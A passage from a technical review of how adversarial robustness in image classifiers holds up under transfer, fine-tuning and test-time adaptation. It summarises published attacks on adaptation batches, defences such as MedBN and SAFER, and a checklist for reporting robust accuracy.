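Alhamoud and colleagues also checked whether robustness carries over better between domains that look alike. They measured visual similarity by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of the features a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. FID did not correlate well with how far robustness generalised. An engineer therefore cannot estimate robust accuracy in a new domain from how different its images look, and has to measure it by attacking some labelled images from that domain. In a medical application, adding adversarial images to the training data greatly improved how well robustness generalised and had little effect on natural accuracy.

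Many deployed models are trained on only one source domain. They could lose more robustness than the multi-domain models measured here, because training on several domains may discourage a model from using cues that hold in only one of them, such as the water behind a duck.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, ran a related test with one source dataset at a time. They froze all but the last layer of an adversarially trained network and trained a new last layer on labelled natural images from another dataset. The network needed a new layer because the classes changed, which makes this a harder change than a domain shift with fixed classes. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last column of the table is s, calculated from their figures.

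| Source of the frozen features | Target | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, no transfer | 59.9% | 22.8% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.7% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, no transfer | 87.3% | 45.8% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 11.6% | 28% |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | the same half | 65.0% | 25.2% | 39% |
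| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | the other half | 58.5% | 15.9% | 27% |

Some robustness transfers from a robust source network in every case, whereas with an ordinary source network robust accuracy was 0.00% on every target. But the share of robustness that survives drops considerably, even between two halves of one dataset whose photographs have the same size and style. That fits the finding that visual similarity is a poor guide, although the two halves also contain different classes.

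Shafahi and colleagues also transferred a robust ImageNet network, this time with a budget of 5/255. It had 59.1% natural and roughly 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and 88.3% and 22.7% after transfer to CIFAR-10. They conclude that the transferred model keeps most of the original robustness. But the share s falls from about 46% to 26%. Much of this loss doesn't show in the robust accuracy because natural accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset.

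### Natural accuracy after adaptation without labels

The usual response to a domain shift is to update the model on unlabelled images, which can greatly improve natural accuracy. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recomputed the normalisation statistics from only 32 corrupted images. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, compared with the 50.7% that Schneider and colleagues reached using all the images of each corruption. A network that already had special training against corruptions also improved, from 58.1% to 63.3%, so recomputing the statistics adds to the benefit of that training.

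The gains depend heavily on the type and strength of corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared a frozen Wide ResNet with three adapted versions on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using batches of 200 images. The table gives natural accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

| Severity | Frozen | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
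| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Recomputing the statistics accounts for most of the improvement, adding 12.2 points over all conditions compared with 13.3 for Tent. The benefit was 26 to 28 points on noise but only about 5 on weather effects, where the frozen model was already fairly accurate.

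Adaptation lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, for which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. Guha Majumdar and Saha explain that there was almost no shift to correct. Statistics from 200 images may then be a noisier version of the stored ones.

Their version of EATA, which updates only on selected images, differed from plain recomputation by an average of 0.09 points, probably because it skips an image if the cosine similarity between its class probabilities and the running average of earlier ones exceeds 0.05. If earlier predictions spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 to that average. The filter would then reject almost every image, so the small difference is weak evidence of how EATA performs with looser settings.

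These experiments measured natural accuracy and used source networks with ordinary training. Such networks have almost no robust accuracy to lose at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, so testing whether adaptation damages robustness requires a source model that has some.

### Recomputed statistics under attack

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) tested whether recomputing the normalisation statistics changes robust accuracy, with no domain shift other than the attack itself. They hypothesised that perturbations move a network's internal features away from the means and variances stored during training, so the normalisation layers no longer fit. They passed attacked CIFAR-10 validation images through a small ResNet and found that many channels drifted from their stored statistics, with similar errors from batch to batch.

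They then replaced the stored statistics with those of the attacked batch, usually 128 images, and changed nothing else. One of their attacks was the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD without the random starting point. Each pair in the table gives accuracy first with stored statistics, then with batch statistics.

| Dataset | Budget, pixels scaled 0 to 1 | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under BIM |
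| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 1.5% → 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 7.3% → 18.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.0% → 18.0% |

On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose by more than 60 points with almost no loss of natural accuracy. The trade-off was clearer on the two CIFAR datasets, where natural accuracy fell by 5 and 10 points. This agrees with the harm Guha Majumdar and Saha saw when there was little shift to correct.

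Whether the networks really became harder to fool depends on how the attacker computed the perturbations. An attack that takes the new statistics into account would do the following at each step:

1. Pass the perturbed batch through the network and compute the means and variances from that batch.
2. Compute the loss with those values, and include in its gradient the effect that each pixel has on the means and variances.
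3. Update the perturbations and recompute the statistics before the next step.

Awais and colleagues do not report whether their attack used batch statistics. If they computed the perturbations with the stored statistics and then scored the model with batch statistics, the attack targeted a slightly different model from the one under test. Such a mismatch can weaken an attack, as it did when Mądry and colleagues tested their network on perturbations computed from a separately trained copy. The 69.3% on MNIST is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower the figure considerably.

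The composition of the batch also matters. Every image in it had been attacked, so the batch statistics could reflect a shift common to all of them. If an attacker controls one image in a batch with 127 natural ones, the statistics will mostly reflect the natural images and may do very little to correct the shift in the attacked one.

Further results make the size of the effect more uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the gain under BIM was 27 points for a 38-layer ResNet but only 4 for VGG16, an older design. The gain was also smaller after adversarial training. Batch statistics then raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under BIM by 30% in relative terms, compared with 102% after ordinary training. Awais and colleagues expected this, because stored statistics that already include attacked images should fit an attacked batch better.

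They also trained networks that never use stored statistics. These networks give a cleaner test of whether stored statistics do harm, because an attack on them doesn't have to account for a switch of statistics. Under PGD, three alternatives classified between 29.0% and 39.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 23.8% for ordinary batch normalisation. This gain of 5 to 15 points supports the hypothesis, but the advantage was not consistent. One alternative, Fixup, did worse than batch normalisation under the Carlini–Wagner attack (17.9% against 23.7%), which uses a different loss, and a network with no normalisation did worse under a single-step attack.

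### Adapting models that are already robust

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, mainly study attackers who insert malicious images into the adaptation batch. In an appendix, they adapt adversarially trained models to natural images from the ordinary CIFAR test sets, with no attacker present. The change was from the perturbed images the models had trained on to unperturbed ones, with no new weather or sensor.

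The table shows natural accuracy for eight networks. Soft pseudo-labels are training targets that contain the model's probabilities for every class, instead of just its top class.

| Dataset and network | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics only | Soft pseudo-labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28, first model | 87.02% | 87.00% | 91.62% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28, second model | 88.25% | 86.35% | 93.07% |
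| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28, third model | 87.49% | 87.42% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 84.38% | 87.63% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34, first model | 65.93% | 67.37% | 74.06% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34, second model | 60.38% | 55.37% | 62.19% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34, third model | 64.07% | 61.94% | 68.11% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-20 | 67.31% | 64.17% | 70.21% |

Soft pseudo-labels raised every network's accuracy, by an average of 3.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on CIFAR-100. The improvement must have come mostly from the parameter updates, because recomputing the normalisation statistics lowered accuracy for seven of the eight networks. That drop also suggests that normalisation is not the whole reason adversarially trained models have low natural accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the low accuracy to normalisation, because natural and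 attacked images produce different feature statistics.

After adapting to corrupted but unattacked images from CIFAR-100-C, adversarially trained models can have over ten percentage points more error than ordinary models adapted to the same images. This is consistent with the gains in the table, which compare an adversarially trained model before and after adaptation, on uncorrupted images. An adversarially trained model can improve through adaptation and still have more error than an ordinary model that started far ahead.

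Wu and colleagues' own figures contain both effects. Their ordinary Wide ResNet-28 has 78.8% natural accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the four adapted robust networks average 68.6%. Adaptation has closed part of the gap and left about ten points, although the networks differ in size. On corrupted images the outcome depends on the dataset:

- On CIFAR-10-C, adapted robust models beat the adapted ordinary model, one of them by about 5 points.
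- On CIFAR-100-C, they did worse than the adapted ordinary model but better than the same ordinary model without adaptation.
- On ImageNet-C, robust models were about 10 points behind before adaptation and roughly level after it. At the highest severity, the adapted robust models were about 10 points ahead.

So adversarial training does not always make a model worse at adapting, as measured by natural accuracy. The appendix gives no robust accuracy for the eight adapted networks. One of them reached 93.1% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, within two points of an ordinary network, but it may have become much easier to attack during adaptation.

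None of these experiments on unlabelled adaptation measured robust accuracy after an update to a real domain shift. Awais and colleagues measured it without a domain shift. Benz and colleagues and Guha Majumdar and Saha had a shift but reported natural accuracy. Wu and colleagues adapted robust models to corrupted images and attacked the adaptation, but they counted how often malicious images changed the predictions for other, unaltered images rather than measuring robust accuracy. An experiment to fill this gap would adapt one copy of an adversarially trained model to unlabelled foggy images, keep another copy frozen, attack both copies on labelled foggy images, and report natural and robust accuracy for each.

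### Labelled fine-tuning on natural images

The closest evidence comes from labelled fine-tuning, where several experiments have tracked robust accuracy while a network trained on natural images. In one, Shafahi and colleagues divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random values, retrained it on natural images from the original dataset, and measured robust accuracy. They then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on.

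Retraining only the final layers raised robust accuracy slightly, but robust accuracy dropped suddenly once the retraining reached far enough back into the network. The researchers conclude that robustness lies mostly in the earlier layers, which extract features, and that training these layers on natural images can erase it.

Freezing those layers limits natural accuracy in a new domain, so Shafahi and colleagues also tried letting them change under a penalty:

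loss = CE( f(x), y ) + λ · ‖ z(x) − z₀(x) ‖

Here z(x) is the list of features that the current network passes to its last layer, and z₀(x) is the same list from the original robust network. Increasing λ keeps z(x) closer to z₀(x) during fine-tuning. In the experiment, a robust CIFAR-100 network was fine-tuned on labelled natural images from CIFAR-10 and then attacked at a budget of 8/255.

| λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
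| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.01 | 77.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Features frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

When the penalty was close to zero, the network lost its robustness, even though it had started out robust and nobody had attacked the training process. At λ = 0.005, natural accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with frozen features, and robust accuracy was practically the same. Reducing λ to 0.001 added another 6.8 points of natural accuracy but removed 12.9 points of robust accuracy.

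The frozen row is not an exact control, because only its training used random crops and similar changes to the images. With the penalty, the network was still much less robust than one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The penalty preserved the source network's robustness, which was fairly low on the new classes.

Shafahi and colleagues also used the same dataset as source and target, so the only shift was from attacked images to natural ones. Wu and colleagues' networks adapted to the same shift without labels. With λ = 0.0001, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.25% to 87.81% and robust accuracy from 45.84% to 46.54%. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and robust accuracy from 22.76% to 23.95%. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack also improved slightly. A robust model can therefore gain a little natural accuracy without losing robustness, at least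 if it has labels and a penalty that limits changes to its features. Soft pseudo-labels brought larger average gains without such a penalty, but it is unclear how much of those gains came at the expense of robustness.

Weak attacks can also make a fine-tuned model look robust. When Shafahi and colleagues added five layers to an ordinary ImageNet network and trained them on CIFAR-100, the model classified 6.61% of images correctly under PGD but none under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They suspected that the difference came from vanishing gradients, a problem Croce and Hein describe.

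### Robust accuracy over the course of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' experiments show when the loss occurs. They fine-tuned 231 models from a vision transformer that had ordinary training on 14 million ImageNet images. They used seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets, and used five of the datasets for attacks. Early in training they attacked the models every 50 steps, because measuring once per pass through the data would have missed much of the change.

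With all seven methods, robust accuracy peaked within the first three passes and then fell, as in the Caltech-256 runs. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable as natural accuracy rose its last 2 points, but on sets of bird species and dog breeds, it fell sharply over roughly the last 10 points. Li and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 needs less new learning because its classes already appear in the pretraining data, while telling 200 bird species apart requires fine details that an attacker can easily alter.

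The early rise may not occur when a deployed classifier adapts to a new domain. Li and colleagues attribute it to the newly added parameters, which start at random values and first have to learn the task. A model with untrained output weights answers almost at random, and robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so both start low and have to rise together. A deployed model already recognises its classes, so further training on natural images could begin near the peak or past it.

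To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted the natural and robust accuracy of each method's checkpoints and discarded every checkpoint that another one beat on both. They then calculated the area under the remaining points. For example, a checkpoint with 80% natural and 25% robust accuracy and another with 90% and 10% would both remain and give an area of about 0.2. A larger area means the method offers better combinations of the two accuracies.

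| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BitFit | the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | small compressed added layers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | factors that rescale features | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | compact changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
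| Adapter | small added layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | everything | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | the last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter, which acts around the attention layers, for complex ones. The figures only partly support this. BitFit is far ahead on the two CIFAR datasets but trails Compacter by just 0.01 on the other three, so a user who always picked BitFit would lose very little. The percentages in the paper's text also disagree with its table. Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256 according to the text, but 24% above according to the listed areas.

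Linear probing has the smallest area on three datasets, the second-smallest on birds and the third-smallest on Caltech-256, although Shafahi and colleagues found that freezing the features protects robustness. The results differ because Shafahi and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network, whose features were already robust, while Li and colleagues started from an ordinary one. Li and colleagues also tested with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, at which an ordinary model still has some robust accuracy. Their results describe how ordinary models change during fine-tuning, and they leave adversarially trained models to future work.

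Their sixth dataset, DomainNet, contains the same classes in six styles, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They fine-tuned a model on one style and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose early, levelled off, then declined slightly late in training. Full fine-tuning, which had a poor trade-off between natural and adversarial accuracy, reached the highest peak accuracy on the unseen styles, averaging 73% against 61% for linear probing. The paper calls this accuracy "OOD robustness", but it is natural accuracy under domain shift. Choosing a fine-tuning method by its accuracy in new domains can therefore favour one that does badly against an attacker.

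## Attack studies: what robust accuracy means when the model keeps changing

The fine-tuning experiments attacked saved copies of a model, which did not change during the attack. Robust accuracy is harder to measure when a model adapts during use. Its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so an attacker can cause mistakes on images they never altered. The model may also change after the attacker computes a perturbation but before it classifies the image, so the measured accuracy depends on how well the attacker can predict the update.

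### One outlier in a batch

In a simplified example, a network recomputes the mean of a single feature over a batch of five images and subtracts it, without dividing by the standard deviation. The network labels an image "van" if its feature value is more than 1.5 above the batch mean and "lorry" otherwise. Four images from ordinary users have the values 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the attacker's image has the value 3. The mean is 4, so the image with the value 8 is 4 above it and the network correctly labels it "van".

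The attacker now submits a different fifth image, with the value 28. The mean rises to 9, the van's value is 1 below it, and the network classifies the van as "lorry". Neither the picture of the van nor the network's trained parameters changed. A frozen model would have subtracted its stored mean and classified the van the same way both times.

The class assigned to an image x is f(x; B), where B is the whole batch, so an attacker can change x or the other images in B. Robust accuracy as defined for a frozen model covers only changes to x. Studies of attacks through the other images report different measures, which cannot substitute for robust accuracy. They report either the accuracy on untouched images in a batch that contains malicious ones, or a targeted success rate, which is the share of trials in which one chosen untouched image receives the wrong class that the attacker wanted.

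Methods such as Tent also update parameters from the batch, which gives malicious images a second way to do harm. The harm can outlast the batch because the next batch starts from the updated parameters. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that they are usually less accurate than methods that use a batch.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

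Wu and colleagues were the first to measure this risk, using their Distribution Invading Attack. Their attacker knows the model's current parameters, can read every image in the batch, and controls a small share of them. The table shows the targeted success rate in batches of 200 images with medium corruption. Each range covers six adaptation methods, including recomputed statistics, Tent and several kinds of pseudo-label.

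| Dataset | Malicious images per batch | Targeted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23.2–25.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 82.9–92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 26.1–46.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 57.9–80.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 92.8–99.5% |

The often-cited attack success rate of over 92% with 5% malicious images holds only for ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks using the same share of malicious images succeed about a quarter of the time.

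Other attacks instead tried to cause as many mistakes as possible. When 10% of the images were malicious, the accuracy of a model with recomputed statistics on the untouched ImageNet-C images fell from 52.2% to 21.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, it fell from 89.3% to 72.0% when 20% were malicious.

Most of the damage came through the normalisation statistics. Wu and colleagues ignored parameter updates when they computed the malicious images, and the attack still worked against methods that update parameters, though usually a little less well. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the attack also succeeded less often against a VGG network with 16 normalisation layers (79.1%) than against a ResNet with 28 (92.8%).

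For these figures, the malicious images could take any valid pixel values instead of staying within the usual perturbation budget, because the attacker was not trying to disguise them. With a budget of 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious images per batch (16%) to come close to 100% on ImageNet-C.

### Attackers who know less

The Distribution Invading Attack assumes that the attacker can read other users' images and the current parameters of a remote service, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also needs the true labels when it aims for general damage. Two later studies each dropped some of these requirements. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents an attack that doesn't need the true labels. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents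 one that doesn't need other users' images or the current parameters.

| Study | Parameters the attacker knows | Other users' images | Labels of those images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | current | yes | yes, for general damage |
| Rifat and colleagues | current; original only in a further test | yes | no |
| Su and colleagues | original only | no | no |

Rifat and colleagues found that the older attack loses most of its effect when the attacker has no labels and uses the model's own predictions instead. They then designed an attack that needs no labels and disrupts how the features of the untouched images cluster by class. The table gives accuracy on untouched images for a model with recomputed statistics, when the attacker perturbs 20% of each batch within a budget of 8/255.

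| Attack | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, true labels | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, predicted labels | 79.0% | 53.7% |
| Rifat and colleagues' attack, no labels | 61.1% | 48.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the attack that did not use labels did more damage than the earlier attack that used them. It was almost as effective when the attacker knew only the model's original parameters, leaving 64.0% accuracy. With 5% of the batch perturbed, accuracy was 74.9%. These results show that keeping labels secret does not protect the model, but they don't cover attackers who cannot see the other images in the batch.

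Su and colleagues tested that case. The attacker starts with the published model and learns about later versions only from the outputs for images the attacker submits. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images that the attacker did not modify, at the highest corruption severity, in a continual run with attacks spread evenly through the stream. CoTTA and ROID are continual methods that keep a slowly moving average of the model's parameters. The frozen model scores 56.2%.

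| Method | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, adjusted to the limits | Worst of seven attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tent | 80.3% | 74.0% | 26.1% |
| EATA | 82.0% | 81.1% | 54.8% |
| CoTTA | 83.5% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| ROID | 83.6% | 82.2% | 80.9% |

These methods look fairly safe under the adjusted older attack, and Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier studies suggested. Under their own attacks, however, Tent ends up 30 points below the frozen model, so anyone who expects such an attacker would do better not to adapt with Tent. CoTTA and ROID lose less than 3 points, which Su and colleagues attribute to the moving average because it limits how far any one batch can shift the model. This protection was weaker on ImageNet-C, where an ordinary cross-entropy attack concentrated in part of the stream lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 37.5% to 27.6%.

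On CIFAR-100-C, however, one poisoning method raised Tent's accuracy from 39.8% to 66.1%. Without an attacker, Tent was less accurate than the frozen model, which scored 53.8%. Tent's own updates were already lowering its accuracy over the long stream, and the poisoned images happened to interrupt this decline. Reporting only the accuracy under attack would have made Tent appear to work well.

An attack can also target only certain images. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) report about 90% success on images that carry a chosen marker. They also report that the model's overall pattern of predictions stays close to normal, so monitoring it may not reveal the attack.

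### Defences and their cost in natural accuracy

Attacks succeed less often when the starting model is adversarially trained, possibly because its normalisation layers were exposed to shifted features during training. Wu and colleagues found that robust base models cut the targeted success rate by about 80% with 8 malicious images per batch on ImageNet-C, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time with 32. In their tests, adapted robust models had about the same natural accuracy on ImageNet-C as ordinary ones.

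The drop in natural accuracy from adversarial training was much larger in Koziak and Guo's *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). They used PACS, a dataset with the same classes in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested a model on each style after training it on the other three. Averaged over the four styles, the frozen model had 80.1% natural accuracy after ordinary training and 58.1% after adversarial training.

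Wu and colleagues also tried the blend of stored and batch statistics that Schneider and colleagues used for small batches, but gave the stored values a fixed weight τ. In the van example, suppose the stored mean is 4. With τ = 0.6, the attacked mean becomes 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, the van lies 2 above it, and the model's answer is right again. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. At τ = 0.6, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded against robust models about 20% of the time. Using only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack moves the features most, gave further protection but lowered accuracy by about 2%. Wu and colleagues say that these measures don't solve the problem, because an attacker can add more images. The blend helped less against the attack without labels. Rifat and colleagues put 80% of the weight on the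 stored statistics and measured 65.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under that attack, compared with 61.1% undefended and 80.0% without an attack.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the batch mean with the median. The median of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 28 is 4, so the van stays 4 above the centre and the answer is correct. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, but that the median stays within the range of the untouched values if those are the majority.

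That bound still allows some movement, and MedBN protects the spread less well than the centre. It averages the squared distances from the median, so one outlier can inflate the standard deviation. If the van example includes division by this standard deviation, the van's feature falls from 2.15 to 0.37 after the attack, and a later layer might respond very differently to those two values. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but lowered ordinary accuracy considerably.

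SAFER, Koziak and Guo's method, deals with attacked images whose own labels are at stake. It works as a wrapper around Tent or another adaptation method:

1. Make four altered copies of each image, each with at least one smoothing or frequency filter, which weakens fine perturbations.
2. Compare the features of the five versions, and drop the version that agrees least with the others.
3. Average the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree.
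4. Use the average as the model's answer and as the input to the adaptation method's usual update.

The table compares the costs and benefits, but its rows cannot be ranked because the measures under attack differ. In the MedBN rows, the attacker controls 20% of each CIFAR-10-C batch and 10% of each ImageNet-C batch, and the model only recomputes its statistics. In the other rows, the attacker perturbs every test image. SUN09 is a set of photographs from another benchmark of this kind.

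| Defence and test | Natural accuracy, without → with | Under attack, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedBN, CIFAR-10-C | 85.1% → 84.8% | targeted success 83.9% → 19.2% |
| MedBN, ImageNet-C | 33.4% → 30.5% | targeted success 97.8% → 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, frozen model, PACS | 80.1% → 58.1% | accuracy 37.6% → 57.8% |
| SAFER with Tent, PACS | 85.4% → 84.6% | accuracy 27.8% → 79.8% |
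| SAFER with pseudo-labels, SUN09 | 65.6% → 51.0% | accuracy 4.7% → 41.3% |

Koziak and Guo report that SAFER usually loses one to two points of accuracy on PACS and the benchmark that includes SUN09, but the last row shows a loss of almost 15. The method also multiplies the computation by passing five versions of each image through the network. Compressing each image as a JPEG before giving it to Tent provides much of the same benefit with less computation. On PACS, this left 84.6% natural accuracy and 75.8% under attack, so comparing versions adds 4 points to what compression alone achieves.

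MedBN's measured robustness depends on the attack. Park and colleagues tested an attack designed around the median, which succeeded in 7.5% of trials against Tent with MedBN, compared with 18.4% for their plain attack. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the plain attack, so the special attack's lower success rate is little evidence that the defence is robust. Rifat and colleagues report that MedBN is largely ineffective against their attack, even when the attacker computes the perturbations on a network with ordinary normalisation.

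On PACS, MedBN did not help when the whole stream was attacked. Tent averaged 27.8% without it and 25.0% with it. Park and colleagues' theorem predicts no protection in this case, because untouched images are no longer the majority.

The PACS results also provide some of the missing evidence on whether adaptation without labels damages robustness under a real domain shift. Tent raised average natural accuracy from the frozen model's 80.1% to 85.4% but lowered accuracy on fully attacked streams from 37.6% to 27.8%. Accuracy under attack fell in three of the four styles but rose on cartoons, from 22.9% to 35.6%. Because Tent was adapting to the attacked images, it is unclear whether adaptation made the model easier to fool or the attacked images disrupted the adaptation. Koziak and Guo also computed the perturbations on a separate model, so the accuracies under attack are upper limits on robust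 accuracy.

### Who moves last

In the min-max problem of adversarial training, the engineer fixes the model and the attacker then responds to it. Test-time adaptation can reverse the order, because the model updates after it has received the attacked images. *Test-Time Adaptation and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) asks whether this helps the defender, and calls the reversed game a maximin threat model. With L for the loss, θ for the parameters and x′ for the attacked images,

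max over x′ of min over θ of L(θ, x′) ≤ min over θ of max over x′ of L(θ, x′)

Moving second can never hurt a defender who responds as well as possible. An invented example shows how much it might help. Suppose there are two models and two attacks, with these error rates:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 60% | 20% |
| Attack B | 20% | 60% |

A defender who must choose a model before the attack faces 60% error with either one, because the attacker picks the attack that matches it. A defender who sees the attacked images first can switch to the other model and reduce the error to 20%. The 2021 paper proves that such an advantage exists for one Gaussian data model. For deep networks, it reports experiments but no proof.

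The inequality assumes that the defender finds the best θ, which is hard without labels. A real method follows a fixed rule, such as lowering entropy. If the rule is to use whichever model is more confident, and the attacker can make the broken model more confident, the error is 60% again. An attacker who knows the rule in effect moves last, because they can work out the defender's response before submitting anything.

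In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined published defences that run an extra optimisation for each input to resist attack, using attacks that took this optimisation into account. Most of the defences had looked strong in their original tests, but none significantly improved on the underlying fixed model, and some made it weaker while also slowing it down. These results cover only the defences tested and don't prove that adaptation can never help.

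SAFER shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its protection held when Koziak and Guo replaced PGD with AutoAttack, still computed in advance on another model. It collapsed under an attack that averaged over SAFER's random alterations and followed the gradient through them. The SAFER paper presents the method as a defence against attackers who cannot do this.

In many tests, the attacker never gets that chance. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces TTAC++, which groups the features of incoming images into clusters and aligns each cluster with a class from the source domain. One of the paper's target datasets consists of adversarial images that are fixed before adaptation begins. The test treats the attack as another domain shift, like fog or noise, and measures how well the model recovers from it.

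Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model classifies 300 of 1,000 such images correctly before adaptation and 600 after it, because it has learned to handle those perturbations. A new attack on the adapted model might still leave only 280 images correctly classified. Robust accuracy would then have fallen by 2 points, even though accuracy on the fixed images rose by 30. That gain is useful if the attacker prepared every image in advance and will not make new ones, but it does not estimate robust accuracy against an attacker who can respond to the update.

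### What a paper needs to report

Two robust accuracies for adapting models are comparable only if both papers state the following:

- the perturbation budget, the type of attack, the batch size and the share of each batch that the attacker controls
- whether the score covers the attacked images or untouched images in the same batch
- whether the attacker knows the original or current parameters, the update rule, the other images and their labels
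- whether the authors computed the perturbations before adaptation or against the model as it updates, and whether the attack accounted for the update and any randomness in the defence
- whether the model resets between batches, and how the attacks are spread over the stream
- natural accuracy with and without the defence, and both accuracies for the same model left frozen

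## Adversarial training with labelled source images and unlabelled target images

Unsupervised domain adaptation ends before deployment, so an attacker faces a fixed model and robust accuracy again has its usual meaning. Adversarial training is difficult here because it requires true labels, and the target images, on which the model will be attacked, have none.

Most methods for this setting add a defence to an existing adaptation method, whose loss usually has two parts:

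loss = CE( f(x_s), y_s ) + DA( x_s, x_t )

Here x_s is a source image with label y_s, x_t is a target image, and DA is small when the network's features are similar in both domains. In DANN, a widely used method, a small extra network called the discriminator is trained to predict an image's domain from its features, and the rest of the network is trained to prevent this. The word "adversarial" in the full name, domain-adversarial neural network, refers to this contest, not to perturbed images.

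### Why the obvious remedies fall short

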